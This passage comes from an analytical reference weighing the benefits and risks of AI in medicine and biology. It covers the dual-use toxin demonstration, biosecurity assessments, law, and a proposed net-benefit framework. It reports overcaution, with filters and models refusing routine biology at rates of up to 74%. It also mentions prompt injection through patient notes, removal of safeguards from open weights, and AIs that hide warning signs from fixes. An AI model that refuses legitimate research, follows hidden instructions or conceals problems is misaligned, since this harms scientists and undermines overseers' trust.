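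Von Csefalvay's claim that existing weapons are effective enough implies that d is already close to 1. That is plausible for a state with trained chemists, but the calculation also depends on AI changing neither m nor the number of people who try. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. An AI that could also advise on practical work might raise m, though this concern applies more to general-purpose models than to the software in the demonstration.

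Von Csefalvay adds that the opportunity for misuse has existed for a long time and little harm has come of it. This is another argument from a clean record, and it is weaker here than in radiology because governments hide weapons programmes, and years without an attack can't rule out a rare but very large one.

*AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an essay by Chris Bassil published by Asimov Press, argues that the difficulties of chemistry and manufacturing help explain why AI has not produced miracle cures, and will probably also prevent it from producing apocalyptic poisons in the near term. The comparison with medicines is only partly right. Many drug candidates fail because they don't help patients or have harmful side effects, and a poison doesn't have to pass either test. The failure rate of AI-designed drugs is therefore a poor guide to how often a harmful design would fail.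 The essay's conclusion is stronger in another respect, since drug companies have laboratories and years to work in the open, which few people planning an attack would have.

The researchers replied that they wanted to raise awareness. Ekins told Scientific American, "We don't want to portray these things as being bad", and he and Urbina described their work as a first step. They had noticed that nobody had trained them to consider misuse and that machine-learning research did not require it. They returned to the subject in July 2022 in *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). In a podcast interview the following month, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), two of them discussed why governments should address the problem earlier.

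Most of their recommendations would cost little. They wanted scientific conferences to discuss misuse, universities to teach science and computing students about it, funding applications to include statements about broader impact, and researchers to have a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical uses. They also proposed that developers control access to their models, for instance by checking users' credentials.

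Von Csefalvay objects that these measures would not stop a determined state. That is probably true, but a hotline or a lecture could still help with a careless developer or a suspicious colleague. A small marginal risk is a better argument against a costly licensing system than against teaching chemistry students about misuse.

### Assessments since 2022

Since the demonstration, expert bodies have mostly studied biological risks. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of American experts, found that existing tools could design simple biological molecules such as toxins, but that any resulting threat would probably be local. The committee found the tools much less able to make an existing pathogen more dangerous, partly because suitable training data were scarce. It concluded that no available tool could design a new virus.

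That last finding did not hold for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for policymakers, describes a biological AI model that had since generated a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria rather than people, so this did not show that AI could design a human pathogen, but it did show that a list of things AI can't do may be out of date within a year.

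The committee had expected rapid change and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the US government would monitor the available training data and the tools' capabilities, and reassess the risk whenever either passed a preset threshold. Someone claiming that a domain is net benign could likewise state in advance which new capability would require reassessing that claim.

The committee's finding about physical work has held up better. It found that AI tools don't necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical product, although automated laboratories might. The International AI Safety Report likewise says that some experts still consider equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures serious obstacles for novices. The report does not settle how much AI adds to the overall risk.

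Both the critics and the people they criticise have very little direct evidence, partly because the experiments are hard to do. Testing whether AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, and publishing the results could help an attacker, so researchers use harmless tasks as substitutes. According to the International AI Safety Report, early studies of this kind found little or no benefit from general-purpose AI, but they were small and soon out of date, and a more recent one found that AI without safeguards helped substantially. The National Academies noted "a distinct lack of empirical data" on specialised biological tools.

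There is even less evidence on chemistry. The International AI Safety Report says that chemical risks have received less evaluation than biological ones, and *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper, says the same of dual-use research in general. This makes drug design harder to judge, because the two most prominent AI-assisted drugs, zasocitinib and rentosertib, are both small molecules of the kind chemists make, as were those in the 2022 demonstration. The best-known assessments concentrate on pandemics, which ordinary drug chemistry can't cause, rather than on the kind of harm it might cause.

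Published reviews have found few safeguards on specialised tools. The International AI Safety Report cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the others may not need them, because not every biological tool is useful to an attacker. Another study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, or about 14% of the highest-performing tools. However, the rating took accessibility into account, so open tools were more likely to be rated high.

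Safeguards for specialised tools lag behind those for general-purpose models, and users can remove many safeguards from a model whose weights they can download. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) calls practical steps to reduce the risk from AI in biology "underdeveloped".

Much commercial drug design is less exposed because companies keep their software and data to themselves. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) interviews Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on biological risks by the research organisation RAND. Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, but says that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She suggests restricting the most sensitive datasets to legitimate scientists. RAND is also studying whether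 AI agents reduce the expertise needed to use biological tools. The International AI Safety Report describes developers adding chat interfaces to design software, but says there is little research on how much easier this makes the software to use.

The same tool can also cause harm by accident. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and paid too little attention to laboratory accidents. If AI allows more people to attempt ambitious experiments, some of them will work in places without proper safety procedures. An assessment of drug design that considered only terrorists and hostile states would miss this risk.

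### Who reviews the software?

In most cases, no regulator reviews drug-discovery software before people use it. The FDA examines a drug before a company tests it in patients, but it does not approve the program that proposed the molecule. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI for medicines covered AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and explicitly excluded drug discovery.

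Relying on existing drug tests is reasonable for protecting patients, since a drug has to pass the same tests whoever or whatever designed it. But someone making a harmful compound would skip those tests.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's molecule generator would normally qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a product that a company sells to drug makers, because that depends on how broadly one reads "solely".

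The Act does address biological risk in the most capable general-purpose models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce biological risk, but have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report it. These duties would usually not apply to a narrow chemistry program. A chatbot could therefore face more scrutiny over biological weapons than a program designed to generate molecules.

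American policy concentrates on the point where a design becomes physical. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that no single federal law covers laboratory safety and security. A White House policy from July 2026 restricts dangerous experiments on biological agents, including those based on computer designs. It does not prohibit purely computational research, such as developing a design model, unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern.

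A second policy, released on 5 November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check both the customer and the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the responsibility falls on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

There is a good argument for checking DNA orders. The National Academies point out that a biological design becomes a threat only when someone produces it, and suppliers are easier to supervise than everyone with a computer. But these checks don't cover the small molecules that make up much of drug design. Older restrictions on certain chemicals apply to those, whether or not anyone used AI.

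*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper, proposes reviewing the risks and benefits of biological AI models earlier in their development. The main advantage is that the review can happen before release, since a developer can't recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it. But reviewers would have to predict what people might do with a model, and their predictions could delay a lot of harmless research.

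Some developers already restrict access voluntarily, but this protects the public only as long as they keep the restrictions in place. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. After the 2022 demonstration, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals said it would restrict any models it made available to outsiders.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

Developers of general-purpose models have been much stricter, and biologists complained about it for much of 2026. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quotes an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". When a filter detected a biology question, the system passed it to a less capable model.

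In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced changes that had reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework would now usually get through. But the filter still caught questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development.

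Anthropic defends the original block by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for all users by weeks or months. It also argues that a request's content often doesn't reveal its purpose. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every question about dangerous substances would have obstructed that work.

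LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measured how often such safeguards obstruct legitimate research. LatchBio tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that runs them on 61 routine tasks, which specialists had adapted from published studies. The share of tasks refused ranged from 7% to 74%. GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4% of the tasks, but a separate filter blocked another 40% before the model could respond. The tasks included virology and immunology, where refusals are likely, so the rates would probably be lower across biology as a whole.

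A smaller test shows how a refusal can hinder the user without keeping the information out of reach. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im (2026) describes asking several models how a method of preparing patient samples for genetic diagnosis works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor and four models with downloadable weights all answered, and a molecular biologist graded the best of these open models above the predecessor. The test covered only one question, written by the same biologist who graded the answers, and did not examine how the open models would respond to a dangerous request.

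In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (June 2026), an anonymous biologist makes a broader case against the restrictions. The biologist argues that all technology has harmful uses, so people who want to restrict a particular technology should first prove that it is unusually dangerous. Anthropic claims that the marginal risk is high because Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere, but outsiders can't inspect the tests behind that claim. The biologist examined one of the company's public biology benchmarks and found what looked like several careless errors.

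The secrecy is a fair complaint, although publishing a full test of dangerous knowledge could do harm. Independent experts could address both concerns by examining the tests in private. The biologist also argues that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, which more intelligence can't replace. If so, blocking AI delays new medicines less than critics of blocking fear, but AI also adds less to the risk of an attack.

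The restrictions can be hardest on scientists with few alternatives. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes a researcher who turned to three AI systems while answering the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever. The researcher asks what happens when safeguards restrict work meant to prevent disease. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of OpenAI's forum complains that broad limits add another barrier for scientists in Brazil, who already have unequal access to equipment, software and laboratory supplies. These individual accounts can't show how common the problem is.

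A filter has the same problem as a screening test for a rare disease. If a million biology requests include 10 from people planning harm, and the filter blocks 90% of those and 10% of the rest, it will stop 9 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but malicious requests are surely rare, so most of the people blocked by even a good filter will be honest.

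The filter may be worthwhile if a single successful misuse could start a pandemic, but it is harder to justify when the worst plausible harm is local. Blocking the 9 requests also helps only if the people behind them can't get the same help elsewhere, so the filter's value depends on marginal risk too.

Verifying users could let more honest people through without opening the model to everyone. An Anthropic programme gives verified life scientists access to several of its models with more permissive safeguards, and Guerra's proposal for sensitive data is similar in principle. Whether this helps the researchers in Nigeria and Brazil depends on what counts as proof of legitimacy. A small university laboratory may find that much harder to provide than a large drug company would.

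## Does a specialised system stay specialised?

Biologists ran into Fable 5's filters because they were using a general-purpose model for specialist work. People who exempt medicine from their worries about advanced AI are usually thinking instead of a system that knows only medicine. They reason that a program trained only on scans or proteins can't deceive anyone, resist being switched off or help build a more powerful AI.

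In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on extinction from AI, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that he might make one exception, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, and they would have to stop before it reached the level where such systems "start talking or planning". He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban.

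These conditions exclude many systems that the word "biology" would cover. AlphaFold would probably meet them, since it learned from protein sequences and structures and can't hold a conversation. A chatbot that answers medical questions would fail them, even if nobody asked it about anything else.

### How far a medicine-only AI could go

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, returned to the idea in September 2025 in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*. The note supposes that governments have banned frontier AI everywhere except at one international centre, which must stop at the first sign of danger. It then asks how the centre might get medical research out of an AI without risking everyone's lives.

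The argument starts from the claim that some subjects make an AI dangerous sooner than others. MIRI's guesses for the worst include programming, AI research, human psychology, and game theory, the study of how to act when others are pursuing their own goals. Knowing machine learning helps an AI improve itself, and understanding psychology helps it manipulate people. Everything an AI must know adds to the danger, but medicine adds less than these subjects do.

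General reasoning still helps in medicine, however. MIRI writes that "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world." Suppose an AI has to explain why a drug succeeded in one trial and failed in the next. Patients may have skipped doses, or the first research team may have recruited unusually healthy volunteers. To work this out, the AI has to reason about what people do and why. MIRI expects that if developers keep making an AI better at medicine, it will eventually become more intelligent in general.

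Training the AI on research papers would speed this up, because papers refer to the world outside the laboratory and their details reveal a lot about the people who wrote them. MIRI therefore suggests having a weak AI extract the medical facts and rewrite them in a special-purpose language, then training a new AI on those facts alone. Even that AI could develop its own goals if the centre made it too large and capable.

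The centre would end the project at the first warning sign of the kind that MIRI says Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, routinely showed. Trying fixes until the sign disappeared would be a mistake, because this favours AIs that hide the problem. MIRI thinks the centre might find cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before it had to stop.

MIRI would still prefer that nobody try the plan, which it describes as at best "merely extremely dangerous". It says it would trust at most about ten people to run it, and it doubts that governments should take its word for who those people are.

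If this is right, training an AI only on medicine would delay the danger but not remove it, though the delay might allow a lot of useful research. We don't know how long the delay would last, and MIRI offers no experiment. The size of the benefit depends on whether the cures need less general reasoning than the dangerous abilities do. Removing the human context from the papers might also make the AI worse at medicine, since facts about how researchers chose their patients help a reader judge whether to believe the result.

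The note also gives a reason to doubt that their subject matter keeps today's medical tools safe from this kind of danger. MIRI regards GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as too weak to kill anyone, even though it learned from a vast range of web text. CheXNet, the 2017 pneumonia model, also learned from more than medical images, since it began as a network trained on everyday photographs. Neither system was capable enough to take over anything. A mammogram reader is safe from loss of control, but that does not show that a far more capable system would be safe if it too had studied only medicine.

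### The case for tool AI

Others who fear advanced AI are much more hopeful about specialised systems. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues for "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He thinks it could provide almost everything people want from AI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, makes a similar case in *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy (the ability to pursue goals without supervision). A protein predictor can be far better than any human at its task and still be a tool, because it is not general and does not act on its own.

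Aguirre's three properties are a better test than whether a system's knowledge is limited to medicine, because they also rule out a medical AI that runs its own experiments and decides what to do next. The benefits measured so far support the tool advocates too. The MASAI trial used a product that reads mammograms, and zasocitinib came from physics-based modelling, so neither required an autonomous general system.

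But a faster screening service and a better psoriasis pill are much smaller benefits than a cure for cancer. The disagreement with MIRI is mostly about who would do the general reasoning that harder problems require. If human scientists do it and use narrow tools for the calculations, the AI can stay narrow, but the scientists' speed will limit progress. If developers want the AI to do it, they must give up some of the narrowness that made the tool safe.

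Tool advocates still want narrow systems to follow ordinary rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) recommends holding AI built for one domain to that domain's legal standards and restricting the use of dual-use research to train narrow systems. The second recommendation would make little sense if narrow systems were harmless. A radiology product could therefore be exempt from a ban on superintelligence and still need FDA clearance.

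### General-purpose models doing specialist work

An exemption for medicine would cover the products developers sell, which are not always the specialised tools that advocates say developers could build. Most radiology models are still narrow, but report-drafting software often uses a general-purpose model. A diagnostic system that Microsoft announced in 2025 guides general-purpose models, including OpenAI's, through a patient's case.

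Protein design long seemed to need specialised models. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code. The first test was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. For each of the five targets, some of the designs bound. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives the detailed counts.

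| What the models designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound the target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (very small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New versions of parts of five antibody medicines | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The last two tasks were easier because the models were modifying antibodies, whose general structure is already suited to binding. In the first task, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences (amino acids are the building blocks of proteins) and helped choose which designs to test. The 11% is therefore the success rate of a general model and specialised models working together.

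RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, but that was a separate experiment, so the comparison is only rough. The two approaches were closer on MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing a protein around a required feature. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the three-dimensional designs. OpenAI's latest internal model did better than both, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the test's requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. A drug company that wants binding proteins today can still do well with specialised tools, but it can no longer assume that general models will stay behind.

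For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, GPT-6 first proposed how the new protein and the receptor might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. GPT-6 was therefore planning, which Yudkowsky's exception ruled out, and programming, which MIRI lists among the subjects that make an AI dangerous soonest. The result shows that an AI can do valuable biology while failing every condition of the biology exemption. It does not show that designing proteins made GPT-6 more dangerous, because the model could already plan and program.

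Specialised models can also start out as general ones. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a model for designing proteins. OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to build on its existing knowledge, then trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. Calling GPT-4b micro a protein model is accurate, but a regulator would have to test it to find out how much of its general ability remained.

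### What a domain label leaves out

A label such as "radiology AI" describes what customers buy a system to do. Suppose two companies sell software that drafts chest X-ray reports. One product detects 50 findings and inserts a standard sentence for each. The other sends the image and the patient's notes to a general-purpose model that can also write programs and search the web. The two products might do equally well in a trial of report quality, and a hospital would find them in the same section of a catalogue.

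The first product can make only the mistakes its 50 sentences allow, but the second can invent a finding nobody anticipated or follow an instruction someone has hidden in the patient's notes. Its behaviour may also change when the model's developer updates the model to improve something unrelated to radiology, such as coding. And if the hospital later lets it order scans or send messages, it will already have many of the skills needed to do things nobody tested.

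The vendor can tell the model to discuss only radiology and can block other requests. This narrows the product for ordinary users, but the underlying model keeps its other abilities, and someone may find a way around the block. Restricting what the system can access is a firmer limit. A general-purpose model that receives an image, returns a draft and has no other connections can do little harm beyond a bad report, which a radiologist has a chance to correct.

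### Drawing the line in law

Legislators who want to control the most advanced AI without obstructing medicine have to define this distinction. They have tried at least three criteria: a system's purpose, the amount of computing used to train it, and what it can do.

S. 2604, a July 2025 Senate bill on preparing the US military for artificial general intelligence (AGI), distinguishes narrow AI from AGI by purpose. According to BillTrack50's summary, narrow AI is designed for specific domains, while AGI could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee draws a similar contrast between frontier models, which perform a broad range of functions, and simpler tools that make predictions in a specific context. The committee did not regard the simpler tools as safe, and warned that they can automate discrimination in health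 care and other fields. Purpose is an easy criterion to understand, but a developer can easily claim a narrow purpose, and GPT-4b micro shows that a system designed for one domain may have a general model inside it.

Computing power is easier to measure. According to Congress Docket, another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whatever its field. But a fixed limit becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach the same ability halved each year, after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations could do what once took 10²⁶, and would be well under the limit. The bill allows the definition to be changed later, with the approval of Congress.

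The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, defines superintelligence by its capabilities. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

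The bill also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique for the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen explains that the bill lists six of these characteristics and would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

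The sponsors could reply that a pause is meant to stop today's frontier models. Its effect on medicine is a harder question. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". But the article also lists, among the traits the bill would forbid, the capacity to "uplift" the design of chemical or biological weapons. A narrow drug-design program might have that trait, depending on how a court interpreted "uplift". The dispute over the marginal risk of the 2022 demonstration would then become a question of criminal law.

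The table applies each approach to three medical systems, assuming that the first two used far less computing than a frontier model.

| Basis for the line | Mammogram reader | Molecule generator | Report writer using a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (S. 2604) | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow if judged by its use, general if judged by its model |
| Training computation (S. 2938) | Below the limit | Below the limit | Above the limit if the model is |
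| Capabilities (Sanders–Casar) | Allowed | Possibly banned | Banned if the model has a listed trait |

None of the three approaches would restrict the mammogram reader. The report-writing system is the hardest case, because a ban on its underlying model would take it away from a hospital that used it only for radiology. The vendor could rebuild it on a smaller model without the listed traits, and patients would lose little if the reports were equally good. Drug developers might find such a switch harder if, as with GPT-6's protein designs, the best results came from a model's ability to plan and write code.

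## Criteria for judging that benefits far outweigh risks

A system permitted by the laws in the previous section could still do more harm than good. Finding out whether it does requires adding up its benefits and harms, including the harm from disasters that may never happen.

### Adding a rare disaster to the sum

Let B be the good that AI does in a domain in an ordinary year, and H the harm. Both need the same unit, for instance life-years (one life-year is one more year of life for one person). Let L be the size of a possible disaster in that unit, and p the probability that AI adds to its happening in any one year. The expected net benefit per year is:

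B − H − p × L

The result changes from positive to negative when p reaches (B − H)/L.

Suppose AI saves 1,500 life-years a year in some domain and loses 500 through everyday mistakes, for a routine net gain of 1,000. Suppose also that the worst disaster it could contribute to would kill 250,000 people who each had 40 years left, a loss of 10 million life-years. The break-even probability of that disaster is 1,000/10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

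| Probability of disaster added per year | Expected loss per year | Net benefit per year | Chance that ten years pass without the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | +900 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 | 99% |

In the bottom row, AI does far more harm than good in expectation. Yet there is a 99% chance that ten years of records would show a steady gain of 1,000 life-years a year and no disaster. Averaging those ten years would make the domain look highly beneficial. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without a disaster to show that p is below 1 in 10,000. Estimates of p therefore have to come from near misses, tests of what the tool can do, and analysis of the steps between the tool and the disaster.

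Only the probability that AI adds counts. If a disaster had a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 without AI and 1.05 in 1,000 with it, then p would be 1 in 20,000, and the domain in the example would still have a net benefit of 500 life-years. Attributing the whole risk to AI would instead give a net loss of 9,500 life-years. The added probability can also be negative, for instance if the same software helps researchers produce vaccines sooner.

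Judging products one at a time can hide the risk that AI adds to a domain. If ten companies sell equivalent software, withdrawing any one product leaves the risk unchanged, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero even though the ten products together created the risk. Testing a claim about a whole domain therefore requires comparing it with the same domain without AI.

The sum counts 10 million life-years lost at once the same as 10 million lost one at a time. Someone who thinks destroying a city is worse than the same number of scattered deaths can use a larger L, which lowers the break-even probability. This choice is a value judgement, like the weight on false alarms in the net-benefit formula, and whoever makes it should state it openly.

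### Existing ways of sorting technologies

Four existing approaches help people decide which technologies to encourage or restrict. Each addresses only part of the sum.

| Approach | What it asks | Part of the sum it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technology development | Which technologies should arrive first? | p × L, across many technologies |
| Defensive acceleration | Does this help defenders more than attackers? | Whether p is positive or negative |
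| Marginal-risk analysis | How much risk does this release add? | p, for misuse |
| EU AI Act | What will people use this system for? | H, and some of p × L |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In *Differential technology development*, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed this into a principle for governments and other funders. They modelled it on climate policy, which has favoured low-emission technologies over polluting ones. They point out that the order in which technologies arrive matters, because some reduce the risks from others or can replace them at lower risk. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they explain that people typically apply the idea to potentially catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI and biotechnology.

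This adds that p depends on what else exists, which the sum leaves out. For example, software for designing proteins is less dangerous if every DNA supplier checks its orders. But the principle ranks technologies against each other without setting an acceptable level of risk, and it works only if someone can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technology in general while favouring technologies that help people defend themselves. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Whether a technology helps people defend themselves is easy to judge for a vaccine or a bomb, but harder for a molecule generator, which could help both a drug company and a poisoner. The test is little help in judging a mammogram reader, whose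 main risks are ordinary mistakes. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the plan depends on people choosing to build only what meets the criteria, and on a culture that keeps rewarding them for it long after today's supporters have died.

Marginal-risk analysis comes closest to estimating p. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a version for general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

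1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the model would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to measure the marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still found that most evaluations did not compare models systematically with existing tools. It also warns that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because users can weaken a model's safeguards through further training. It recommends setting triggers for a new evaluation.

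Evaluators should compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase looks small, but the total risk grows to 2.6 times its original level.

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by use. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* puts medical devices in the later group. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's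 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Lewis Silkin also notes that the Act does not classify every AI system in a listed sector as high-risk. But the Act's categories determine which legal duties apply, not whether a system's benefits outweigh its harms. A high-risk system may do enormous good, while one outside the category may do more harm than good. The Act does not cover a molecule generator built solely for research, regardless of what it can design.

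### Seven criteria

The seven criteria below are this reference's own proposal, based on the problems described in earlier sections. No regulator has adopted them as a set, although the second resembles one of the FDA's four factors for exempting a device from review. The seven criteria apply to one use at a time.

1. Researchers have measured the benefit on outcomes. A randomised trial of the whole service would meet this criterion, as would a careful comparison with similar places that lack the AI. The study should count deaths, late diagnoses or something that reliably predicts them, and compare the AI with what people would otherwise get.

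2. People notice errors before the errors do harm. The evidence is a count of how many known errors someone caught in time. If the truth usually emerges too late, as with a missed tumour, the service needs a separate check and evidence that this check finds what the AI missed.

3. The operator re-checks accuracy when conditions change. This requires test results on local data from before each change in equipment, software or population, and a rule for what to do if they are poor. A record of the operator postponing a change because of a bad result would show that the rule has force.

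4. Researchers have given wrong advice to the people who check the AI. The experiment should compare those people with others working unaided, and should include things the AI missed as well as false alarms. If nobody checks the AI, its own error rate has to be low enough.

5. The service has a working fallback. A written plan is not enough. The operator should be able to show results from a recent period without the AI, during which the people or machines that took over had the skill and capacity to cope.

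6. Independent experts have put an upper limit on marginal misuse. They should specify a threat, compare the tool with what is already available, and estimate the most harm that the difference could do. They should also state which new capability would make the estimate out of date.

7. The system does not carry broad abilities into a narrow job. Developers can show this by testing the underlying model for abilities the job doesn't need, such as programming or planning. If the model has them, the operator has to show that limits on its access prevent it from using them.

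The first criterion provides a value for the benefit, B, the next four put an upper limit on routine harm, H, and the last two put an upper limit on p × L, the expected yearly loss from a disaster. A large measured benefit can't make up for having no upper limit on p, the yearly probability of disaster. If a disaster would destroy 10 million life-years and p could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss could be anywhere from zero to 10,000 life-years a year. That uncertainty outweighs any precision in the routine figures.

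To claim that benefits far outweigh risks, a defender must then redo the sum with the least favourable plausible values. For values researchers have measured, these can be the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals. For the rest, they should be the worst figures that an informed critic can support with evidence. Without the evidence requirement, critics could set p at whatever they could imagine, and no technology would pass.

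| | Best estimate | Least favourable plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| Routine benefit per year | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Routine harm per year | 500 | 700 |
| Added probability of a 10-million-life-year disaster | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Net benefit per year | +900 | −100 |

This invented use is probably net benign but does not have a lopsided profile. The table also helps decide what to study next. If experts could lower the upper limit on p to 1 in 50,000, the least favourable total would rise to +200 and the use would pass without any change to the software.

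The test is deliberately strict because it uses every unfavourable value at once. If three independent quantities each have a 1 in 40 chance of being worse than their limits, there is a 1 in 64,000 chance that all three will be. Many worthwhile uses will therefore fail the test. Failure justifies continued scrutiny of a use but not a ban.

### Delay also costs lives

Collecting all this evidence takes time, and people who could have benefited may die in the meantime. For example, Google DeepMind's cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning, according to the company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). If a regulator had delayed the forecasts for a year to collect more evidence, people in the path of that year's storms might have had one less day to evacuate.

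The objection that delay should be counted in the sum is correct. Each year of delay loses the routine gain, B − H, provided the benefit is real. Patients would have lost little or nothing if the older mammography software had been delayed, because it did not improve detection in ordinary clinics.

Suppose a tool would bring a routine gain of 1,000 life-years a year for 20 years. It is probably safe, but it may add 1 in 1,000 a year to the probability of the 10-million-life-year disaster. A two-year study would show whether it does. The table compares the options by their expected gain over the 20 years.

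| Chance that the tool is dangerous | Use it and never study it | Study it first, then use it if safe | Use it during the study, then withdraw it if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19,000 | 17,910 | 19,810 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 17,100 | 18,100 |
| 20% | −20,000 | 14,400 | 12,400 |

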